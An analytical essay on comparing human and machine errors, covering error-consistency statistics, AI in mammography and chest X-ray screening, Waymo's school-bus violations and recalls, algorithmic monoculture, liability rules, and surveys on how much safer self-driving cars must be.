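A new error in one part of a system may not affect the final decision. *RAGFlip* (2026) covers systems that search for relevant passages before a language model writes an answer. In one test, a newer search model, BGE, failed to find a relevant passage for 143 of the 6,484 questions where the old keyword search had found one. Only 24 of these failures turned a correct answer into a wrong one, because the system had already answered the other 119 incorrectly with the keyword search.

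### Error consistency and Cohen's kappa

Psychologists and computer scientists have measured the overlap between human and machine errors mostly through error consistency. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculated it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of cases in which both decision-makers are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance is *e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), where *a* and *b* are their accuracies. Kappa is 1 if they make errors on exactly the same cases, 0 if their errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and negative if their errors overlap less than that.

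In one experiment, ten people and several image networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.068 with people, but 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. The two networks therefore made very similar mistakes, and neither made mistakes much like a person's.

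The errors of more recent vision models overlap more with human errors. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on unusual images, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and humans. The overlap between people also varies widely. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), kappas for pairs drawn from ten observers averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The two studies used different tests, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

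In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) reanalysed earlier comparisons and concluded that the gap between humans and machines is probably real. However, many reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. Even with 400 test images, the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between humans and machines in the earlier work.

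Kappa is a poor test of the strict-subset criterion because it cannot be high when the two error rates differ substantially. In the 10,000-case example, the human is right 95% of the time and the machine 99%. If the human also makes all 100 of the machine's errors, the two are both right or both wrong in 9,600 cases, so *o* is 0.96. The agreement expected by chance, *e*, is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. Kappa is therefore 0.019 / 0.059, or about 0.32, even though the machine meets the criterion.

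| Human errors | Machine errors | Shared errors | New errors | Kappa | Share of machine errors that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.32 | 0% |
| 500 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.19 | 40% |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0.00 | 95% |
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.79 | 20% |

The machine in the last row has by far the highest kappa, but it makes 100 new errors and removes only 100. Klein and colleagues show that when two decision-makers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of cases in which one would have to copy the other to produce the same overlap, if it decided the rest independently. Repeating human errors therefore raises a machine's kappa, which explains the high score here, but someone choosing a replacement wants the machine to avoid those errors.

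Making a model more accurate can therefore lower its kappa with humans. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that this kappa necessarily approaches zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes at least part of the low overlap between human and machine errors in the 2020 experiments to differences in accuracy.

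The share of the machine's errors that the human would not have made is a better measure for deciding whether to replace the human. It is zero whenever the machine makes no new errors, whatever the human and machine error rates are. It should be reported with the number of errors, since a machine that made only two errors, both new, would score 100%.

Shi and colleagues compared a language model with groups of three people. The model was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. It made new errors on 12.7% of all questions, so about 37% of its errors were new.

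### Cancers that only the AI or only radiologists found

Mammography offers some of the best paired data, because screening programmes often have two radiologists read each image and a biopsy can later confirm a cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,356 women in the German screening programme. Two of ten radiologists read each mammogram, and an AI system called Transpara read it independently. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, a conference of doctors decided whether the woman needed further tests.

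This process found 115 cancers. At least one of the two radiologists had flagged 105 of them, including 13 that the AI missed. The AI had flagged 102, including 10 that both radiologists missed.

The AI did better against an average single radiologist. The published totals also show what would have happened if another radiologist had taken over instead of the AI. In this table, a false alarm is a flagged mammogram that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The half cases come from averaging the two radiologists' counts.

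| Replacement for one radiologist | New misses | Removed misses | New false alarms | Removed false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 17.5 | 17.5 | About 500 | About 500 |
| AI | 8.5 | 23 | About 940 | About 620 |

Neither replacement comes close to meeting the strict-subset criterion. The AI adds half as many new misses as another radiologist would, but nearly twice as many new false alarms. The conference dismissed most of these false alarms before they reached the patient. It reviewed 861 mammograms that only the AI had flagged and recalled 149 women, ten of whom had cancer. Without such a conference, an AI would alarm far more healthy women.

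The AI and the radiologists also tended to miss different cancers. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found seven. The AI missed 13 cancers in total, including four of the 12 that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The average radiologist missed two of those 12, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

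Lehnen and colleagues did not count cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed and that were found later. All 13 of the AI's misses were therefore necessarily cancers that at least one of the two radiologists had caught.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* avoids much of this problem. It covers 454 cancers in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer, including many that only ultrasound or another method revealed.

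| | Radiologists found it on the mammogram | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

In this study, the AI missed 183 cancers, but the radiologists caught only 38 (21%) of them. If the AI and the radiologists had missed cancers independently, the radiologists would have caught about 98 of the 183. Both were probably failing on the same difficult images. The study included only women with cancer, so it did not measure false alarms.

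The share of new errors thus depends partly on how hard researchers look for errors that everyone made. In the German study, the share was 100% when the AI was compared with two radiologists and 65% when it was compared with one. A hospital that relied on such a study could overestimate how much the AI's misses differ from its doctors', but it would still know that some are new.

### AI that clears normal chest X-rays

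Even if an AI and a radiologist miss the same number of abnormal X-rays, one may make more serious mistakes. Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested this in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), using X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the AI's results, decided that 1,231 of the X-rays showed something worth reporting and 730 did not.

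The original radiology reports had missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays. The researchers set the threshold of a commercial AI tool so that it also missed 158. Another radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the report. He graded a miss as critical if, for example, he would have phoned the referring doctor immediately, clinically significant if he would have expected some action, and insignificant if he would have expected none.

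| Severity of the miss | AI | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The AI made 27 critical misses, compared with 14 in the radiologists' reports, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. At least 13 of the AI's critical misses must therefore have been absent from the reports. The other two differences could be due to chance. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists do better on serious findings because they take the patient's condition into account when interpreting the image, and the AI does not. The grades reflect one radiologist's judgement, but he did not know the source of each miss, so bias towards his colleagues is less likely.

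With a threshold cautious enough that it detected at least 95.4% of the abnormal X-rays, the AI made no more critical misses than the reports contained. At a sensitivity of 98%, it correctly cleared 385 of the 730 normal X-rays, and at 99.9% it cleared 179.

A sensitivity of 99.9% on 1,231 abnormal X-rays means one miss. This must have been a faint rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman, which the AI missed at all of these thresholds, according to RSNA. The radiology report had missed it too. So on these X-rays, the AI could clear patients without making any new misses.

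It did so by clearing only about 9% of the X-rays and leaving the rest for a radiologist. The researchers also set the threshold using the same X-rays they used to measure the result, so another sample might well contain a new miss. At the 98% threshold, the AI had already missed at least one tumour that the radiologist had reported, in a 67-year-old woman.

### What makes errors overlap

Human and machine errors overlap mainly because some cases are difficult for both. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested an AI on images from the Norwegian screening programme. If the AI had flagged the 10% of examinations with the highest risk scores, it would have missed 7% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening and 62% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next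 appointment.

Many interval cancers show no sign on the earlier mammogram that a radiologist or an AI system could detect. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women, the radiologists could find no sign of cancer even in retrospect.

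A high risk score also does not prove that the AI detected the tumour. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI marked the correct place in 16 of 46 interval cancers but the wrong place in 11. Counting all 27 as successes would understate the overlap between the AI's misses and the radiologists' misses.

Difficulty also helps predict new errors, which are more common where the earlier decision-maker only just succeeded. In one *RAGFlip* test, the new search lost the relevant passage for 1.5% of the questions where the old search had ranked it first, and for 7.6% of those where the old search had ranked it between sixth and tenth.

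Sheng and Lu found a weaker link between low confidence and new errors in language models. They compared multiple-choice questions that flipped from right to wrong after an update with questions that did not. Across the five smaller updates, the old model had been less confident on the flipped question in 74 to 84% of comparisons. On programming problems the figure ranged from 44 to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. A hospital that asked doctors to check only the hardest-looking cases would therefore catch some new errors and miss others.

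Training on human labels should also increase overlap. If radiologists overlook a type of tumour and label those scans as normal, a model trained on those labels will tend to miss it too. A model trained on labels from biopsies or later diagnoses can learn to detect tumours that radiologists missed. Transpara's training data included more than 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers, as well as mammograms that readers had wrongly cleared, which may be one reason it found cancers that both German radiologists missed.

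An AI's errors overlap less with a human's when the two work from different information. A radiologist may know about a patient's symptoms and earlier illnesses, while the AI often receives only the image. The missing information may matter little on ordinary X-rays. In a study that Brady cites, five experienced radiologists were right 77% of the time without clinical information and 80% with it. But the history can be decisive for a few patients even when it barely changes the average, and an AI without it is likely to make errors on those patients that a radiologist would not.

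Machines also avoid some typical human lapses. In a review of 1,269 radiology errors cited by Brady, 22% occurred because the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. Another 7% involved abnormalities outside the area of interest, many of them on the first or last image of a series. Knowable Magazine notes that an AI can examine every pixel without getting tired or distracted. Avoiding human errors reduces the overlap, but it does not count against the machine under the strict-subset criterion.

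Unfamiliar cases are more worrying because they can produce new errors. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on ordinary photographs classified line drawings and objects with misleading textures, and their errors overlapped with people's little more than chance would produce. People recognised many of these images without special training. Similarly, an AI that adds few new errors on a hospital's old scans may add many more when the hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating patients with a disease absent from the training data.

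## When new errors weigh more than removed ones

Nearly every paired comparison of machines with people shows some new errors, so whoever approves a machine has to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose again that a machine adds 40 errors and removes 440. If all errors count equally, the machine is clearly better than the human. Someone who would still keep the human must believe either that a new error is more than 11 times as bad as a removed one, or that adding up errors is the wrong way to decide.

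### Ten thousand children on school crossings

In a thought experiment by Koopman, every car in America becomes autonomous overnight, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings near schools, killed by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen. He guesses that the children's deaths would get far more headlines than the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks there would be good reason for that.

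The example combines three possible objections: the victims are different people from those who would have died before, they are children, and the cars broke the law. We can separate these by changing the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers now kill 500 schoolchildren and 500 men aged 30 each year.

| Version | Deaths per year | Do the cars break the law? | Whose risk rises |
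|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman's original | 10,000 children on school crossings | Yes | Children's, twentyfold |
| Lawful cars | 10,000 children on school crossings | No | Children's, twentyfold |
| Adult victims | 10,000 men aged 30 | No | Theirs, twentyfold |
| Ordinary victims | 10,000 people, in the same proportions as today | No | Nobody's |
| Few victims | 100 children on school crossings | Yes | Nobody's |

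If crashes struck at random in a country of 340 million, only about one of the 10,000 people killed by the machine would also have died under human drivers. Yet few people would object, because everyone's risk would have fallen by three-quarters. So the objection to Koopman's case can't simply be that the machine kills different people.

Making the cars obey the law helps little if 10,000 children still die. The objection also applies when the victims are adults, since men of 30 could fairly ask why they should face twenty times the risk to make everyone else safer. Children have a stronger complaint, because they are worse at judging danger and cannot avoid walking to school, while a man who dies as a passenger could have stayed out of the car.

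If only 100 children died, the headlines would still be terrible, but each child would be five times safer than before. Going back to human drivers would kill 400 more children and 39,500 other people. The lawbreaking would still be wrong, but it would be a reason for a company that knows its cars run red lights near schools to repair them or keep them away, rather than a reason to bring back human drivers. The main objection to replacing human drivers in the original case is therefore that it raises one group's risk, which is worse when that group is vulnerable.

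Koopman's version is extreme, but milder ones raise the same problem. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call this problem risk transfer and give the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In another of Koopman's cases, wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk, while the risk to pedestrians who cannot afford a ride triples. American traffic killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so at triple the risk about 22,600 would die each year. Total deaths would fall by more than two-fifths, but all the remaining deaths would be among pedestrians, who gained least from the cars.

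A defender of the average standard can reply that today's distribution of risk doesn't deserve special protection, since nobody chose it and it is unfair to pedestrians. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles partly supports this view. According to Koopman and Widen, it recommends that no category of road user face more harm than before, but also that the vehicles adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

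Whether risk has moved from one group to another is also an empirical question. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes with pedestrians fell more than injury crashes overall, so there is no sign that risk moved from passengers to pedestrians. But a fall for pedestrians as a whole could hide a rise for a few of them, such as children getting off a bus.

Koopman calls a pattern of incidents with an identifiable common feature a "risk hot spot". The incidents may share a type of victim, a broken traffic rule or a design fault, such as one that lets the car drive into floodwater. They may also share a failure to take more care in dangerous places, or a tendency to protect the car at others' expense, such as by stopping where it blocks an ambulance. He points out that the industry already uses this idea against human drivers when it advertises that computers never drink or text. If that argument is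 fair, patterns of failure particular to a machine should also count against it.

The comparison is fair, but an investigator who looks hard enough can find something in common among almost any group of crashes. A cluster of crashes in similar conditions is a better reason for concern when the machine does clearly worse than human drivers in those conditions, or when its maker could fix the problem at reasonable cost.

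### Complaints before and after the event

Even a machine that raises nobody's risk in advance will harm particular people. A patient it misdiagnoses may learn that his old doctor would have found the disease. He may accept that 440 strangers are better off and still think that their benefit does not justify the harm to him.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism, a theory of morality on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so many small gains to others cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. In his best-known example, equipment at a television station has fallen on a technician named Jones and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones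 at once, however many people are watching.

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. On the *ex ante* view, each person's complaint is the harm she might suffer, discounted by its probability at the time of the decision. On the *ex post* view, the complaint is the full harm to whoever actually suffers it. Scanlon took the *ex post* view in his book, holding that a low probability of harm affects how much care we have to take but does not reduce the complaint of the person we injure.

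Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children would then die, but every child has reason to prefer the second vaccine, so Frick thinks we may use it. The answer changes if we know which 1,000 children have genes that make the second vaccine useless. Those children would be certain to die so that the others could avoid a paralysed leg, and they could reasonably reject the second vaccine.

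The same distinction limits the argument from prior consent, which works only when anyone could suffer the new errors. A machine's errors are often less random than they look. If a model always misreads a certain kind of scan, patients with such scans never had a chance of a correct reading. Their risk looked equal to everyone else's only because nobody knew about the fault. If ignorance were enough to make a risk fair, a company could protect itself by not finding out whom its system fails. A defender of the *ex ante* view therefore needs to add a duty to look for such groups.

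The *ex post* view seems to favour the 40 victims of new errors, but the 440 people harmed by keeping the human could make the same complaint, since each would have been spared if the hospital had chosen the machine. Jones's case doesn't strengthen the 40's complaint, because the viewers would lose only part of a football match, whereas here both groups suffer a wrong diagnosis. When the harms are equally serious, Scanlon allows numbers to break the tie, so that we should save two strangers rather than one. His theory therefore favours the machine.

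One objection to this conclusion is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This may matter for a company that puts a new machine on the road, since its product injures people who would otherwise have been safe. It matters less for a hospital, which is responsible for the errors of its doctors as well as its software. We can also often identify the victim of a new error, while the people spared never find out. That explains why new errors get more attention, but an injury is just as serious when the victim is hard to identify.

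It can also be hard to tell whether a human would have avoided harming the victim. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, describes a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo hit a girl who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car on her way to school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph, so on this comparison the girl was better off with a machine driving.

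Koopman objects that Waymo's reference driver covers only what a person does once the danger is visible. A careful driver may slow down earlier. With other children and a crossing guard nearby, such a driver might have been going well below 17 mph before the girl appeared. Depending on which comparison is right, the machine either reduced her injuries or caused a crash that a careful person would have avoided.

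### One error in every copy

When a tired driver misjudges a gap, the mistake is usually hers alone, but a software fault is present in every vehicle that runs the software. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warn the US Department of Defense that machines with the same design and training will probably fail in identical ways, perhaps all at once.

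Using the same system in many places does not by itself raise the error rate, but it can make failures happen together. Suppose 100 hospitals each face a 1% chance per year that their scan-reading system will fail badly. Whether they use 100 unrelated systems or one shared system that fails everywhere or nowhere, an average of one hospital a year will have a failure. It is practically impossible for all 100 unrelated systems to fail in the same year, but the shared system fails at all 100 hospitals about once a century. The shared system is worse if harm grows faster than the number of failures, for example because a hospital can send its patients to neighbouring hospitals only when their systems still work.

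Sharing a system can also remove second chances. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. The chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the five adopt one model that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, each employer halves its error rate, but the share of qualified applicants rejected by all five rises to 10%, about 300 times what it was.

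Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers can make worse hiring decisions as a group when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any one employer's own method. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues found that systems built from the same training data are more likely to fail the same people. Using products from different companies may therefore protect people less than expected.

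On the road, one event can disable many automated cars at once. In 2024 Koopman and Widen listed power cuts, overloaded mobile networks and faulty updates as possible causes, and noted that forecasts that assume independent failures would not account for them. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Human drivers also struggle at junctions when the lights are out, but they rarely all stop.

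Self-driving cars that run the same software share its faults, but engineers can correct a fault across the whole fleet so that no car needs to make that mistake again. A human driver who learns from a near miss teaches nobody else, and the next generation of drivers has to learn the same lesson. An error repeated across a fleet may therefore do less harm over ten years than one scattered among human drivers, provided that somebody notices it and the repair works.

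### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses tested both conditions. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving past them.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. It had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was in the bus's way, and moved on while the lights were still flashing. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but usually because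 they are impatient or not paying attention, and seldom to get out of the bus's way.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October after a single incident. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the regulator reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened already. One car's violation is evidence about the whole fleet because every car uses the same driving system, whereas one person's violation is only weak evidence about other drivers.

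Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, faster than any driving school could have retrained 3,000 people. Its safety board then reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on 2 December to issue a formal recall. NHTSA's record of the recall lists 12 citations and no collisions.

But the violations continued. By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents and the Atlanta district had documented nine, according to Blad. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports that at least four of the Austin incidents came after the update. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating while its school buses were running, and a district spokesperson said the company refused.

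One of the later incidents was not simply a software fault. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January:

1. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children.
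2. Three human-driven cars passed the bus.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. A fourth human-driven car passed the bus.
5. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.
6. The human-driven car behind the Waymo followed it.

The Waymo did better than the first four human drivers until a person gave it the wrong answer. Drivers on that street made the same error, so it counts as new only if the Waymo is compared with a careful and competent driver, who would have waited.

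Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars were better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in Austin. The claim may be true, but total violations cannot prove it, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. The right comparison is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. The only figure Peña gave for encounters was national: thousands a week for Waymo's cars.

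On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the problem may be solved, but several months later than expected from the first repair.

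Stopped buses are one of several situations where errors cluster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Another recall covered cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. The construction-zone incidents continued, and in November 2026 California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country and issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one, after a collision, for junctions where a police officer directs traffic.

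Over much of the same period, the fleet had about 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than Waymo would expect from human drivers. That average is evidence of safety, but it didn't reflect the errors around buses because no child was hit. A regulator who looked only at crashes would not have found those errors until one of them caused a crash.

The case is a weaker argument for going back to human drivers. Taking every Waymo off the road would probably have caused more injuries, and the Austin district asked only that the cars stay off the road for a few hours on school days. The downside of even this limited request is hard to judge, because some of the passengers would have travelled with human drivers who might also have passed the bus. But restricting certain hours or roads can reduce errors where they are concentrated while keeping most of the benefit elsewhere.

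### Safeguards built for human mistakes

A new error does more harm if nobody catches it. Schneier and Sanders argue that people's mistakes come with useful warnings. These mistakes tend to occur at the edge of someone's knowledge, cluster together and increase with tiredness, and a person who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Language models, they write, make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. A supervisor who checks only the difficult files, or those where a colleague seems unsure, would therefore miss many of the machine's errors.

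They wrote this in January 2025, and later evidence supports only part of it. Machine errors are less random than they suggested. Sheng and Lu found a link between low confidence and new errors, which would give a supervisor some warning.

Safeguards designed for people have also caught machines' errors. Austin's school buses carry cameras to record drivers who fail to stop, and these also recorded the Waymos that failed to stop. In the German breast-screening study, the conference of doctors caught most of the AI's false alarms. But if the AI worked alone, a cancer it missed would never reach the conference.

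Safeguards designed for machines can fail because of people. Waymo's remote assistant was meant to help when the car was uncertain, but on 12 January the car identified the right question and the assistant made the error.

Penalty points on a driving licence work badly for a fleet because they are meant for drivers who each have one body and one record. If Waymo's fleet counts as one driver, it would probably lose its licence for illegally passing school buses 23 times in a few months. But that driver covers two million miles a week, as much as a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover in 200 years. If each car counts as a separate driver, hardly any would have more than one violation, and no car's record would show the pattern. Koopman calls the question complex but insists that ignoring reckless driving until it causes a catastrophe is not the answer.

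Some new safeguards would suit machines better than people. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a language model the same question many times in slightly different words, which would annoy a human expert, and combining the answers. This should help with errors that appear only with some wordings, but it would not help with an error that the model makes every time.

None of this evidence compares how often ordinary institutions catch human and machine errors. A hospital could test this by mixing equal numbers of known human and machine errors, matched for severity, into its files and counting how many of each its usual checks detect. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect that some machine errors will get past checks designed for people, but not to assume that most will.

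### Negligence and strict liability

In law, a good record does not excuse a careless act. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still liable if she negligently kills another. A driver with a faultless 40-year record is still guilty if he gets drunk and runs a red light. His record may reduce the punishment, but the court decides guilt on the facts of the case. Koopman and Widen think the same rule should apply to a computer driver, even one that has halved the death rate.

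They define negligence as a failure to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Under their proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible if a court found that the car's behaviour would have been negligent had a human been driving. In their example, a car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing while its owner sleeps in a seat that the manufacturer designed for sleeping. American courts generally treat an unexcused breach of a traffic law as negligence in itself, so the victim's family would need to prove little more than that the light was red. The manufacturer would pay, and the police would have no reason to arrest the owner.

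The German Ethics Commission preferred to rely on product liability, under which the victim typically has to show that the product was defective. Koopman and Widen would keep that option but consider an ordinary negligence claim quicker and cheaper for common crashes. One video may be enough to prove that a car ran a red light, whereas proving a defect in driving software may require experts, test data and access to the company's code.

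Koopman and Widen's proposal also avoids a difficulty in applying negligence to the engineers. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, explain that fault usually depends on failing to guard against a foreseeable harm, but complex systems can behave in ways their makers did not foresee. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. The designers may never have considered that people in some countries sleep on floor mats. Smart and colleagues would look for fault in what the developers tested and what they told buyers about the product's limits. Koopman and Widen would judge how the machine behaved, so the victim would not have to show what anyone should have foreseen.

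The comparison with a prudent driver doesn't work for machines that have no human counterpart, such as vacuum cleaners. It also leaves some harm uncompensated, because a car can injure people without behaving negligently. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because it brakes for no visible reason. If the law always blamed the driver behind, the fleet would have a perfect fault record despite its poor safety. They therefore want a manufacturer to show that its cars have fewer at-fault crashes and fewer crashes overall than human drivers.

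Strict liability would make the manufacturer pay for the harm its machine causes whether or not anyone was careless. As Smart and colleagues report, the legal scholar David Vladeck made the case for it in 2014:

- People injured through no fault of their own deserve compensation.
- Manufacturers can absorb the cost or spread it among their customers through higher prices.
- Nobody has to pay for long lawsuits about fault that may be impossible to establish.
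- A predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable search for someone to blame.

Strict liability also gives a company a reason to prevent errors that a careful person would have made too. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors, each costing its victim $1,000, and a careful person would have avoided 40 of them. Under negligence the company owes $40,000, and it saves nothing in damages by preventing the other 60. Under strict liability it owes $100,000, and each error it prevents saves it $1,000 in damages.

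Holding the manufacturer strictly liable has a drawback when the machine is only slightly better than the people it replaces and those people remain liable only for negligence. Suppose the human makes 500 errors, 300 of which a careful person would have avoided, and a machine makes 400. At $1,000 per error, the human's employer owes $300,000, while the machine's manufacturer owes $400,000 under strict liability, even though the machine harms 100 fewer people. The extra cost could keep the safer option off the market. Applying strict liability to both would remove this distortion, but would require changing the law for human drivers and doctors.

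Neither rule requires that a machine make no new errors before it starts work. States license 18-year-olds knowing that some will drive negligently, and hold them responsible when they do. Liability can work the same way for a machine that is better on average. The 40 people harmed by its new errors can claim compensation, while the 440 people it spares still benefit. But money is a poor remedy for a death, and a lawsuit for damages usually requires an injury. The cars that passed Austin's school buses broke the law without hitting anyone, so the response was left to traffic police and the safety regulator.

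## How much safer people want machines to be

Police and safety regulators act on behalf of the public, and most people want machines to be much safer than the average human. How much safer they say machines should be depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Nearly all the evidence is about vehicles.

### Four to five times as safe

The best-known figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that self-driving vehicles should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The researchers inferred this figure from people's answers about which risks they would accept. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls, and asked about half of them to judge the risks of human-driven vehicles and the rest those of self-driving ones. For a risk such as one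 death a year for every 10,000 people, respondents could say that they would never accept it, would find it hard to accept, would find it easy to accept, or would fully accept it. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar ratio.

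| Road deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate for today's roads | 188 | 85 |
| Acceptable to half of respondents, human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Acceptable to half of respondents, self-driving vehicles | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The respondents found today's roads unacceptable too. Self-driving vehicles five times as safe as China's present traffic would still kill about 38 people per million each year, 75 times the risk that half of the Chinese respondents would accept. Yet people in both countries travel by road every day. The answers are therefore good evidence that people hold machines to a higher standard than human drivers, but they don't reliably show how much higher. The questionnaire listed eight death risks from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million, each on average almost four times the next, so a fourfold or fivefold gap is little more than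 one step on that scale.

As a check, the researchers asked 120 other South Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Their willingness to ride in it averaged 5.6 out of 10, close to the 6.0 that another group had given a human taxi driver of average safety. A self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver scored 4.6. Even the safer taxi caused more fear than the human driver.

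### Drivers who compare the car with themselves

A driver deciding whether to use a self-driving car has more reason to compare it with herself than with the average driver. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) surveyed American drivers online and found that most thought they drove more safely than average and wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they were. They wanted this level of safety before they would feel reasonably safe in such a car, buy one, or allow them on public roads.

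*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested two explanations in three American studies. One is the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person or better.

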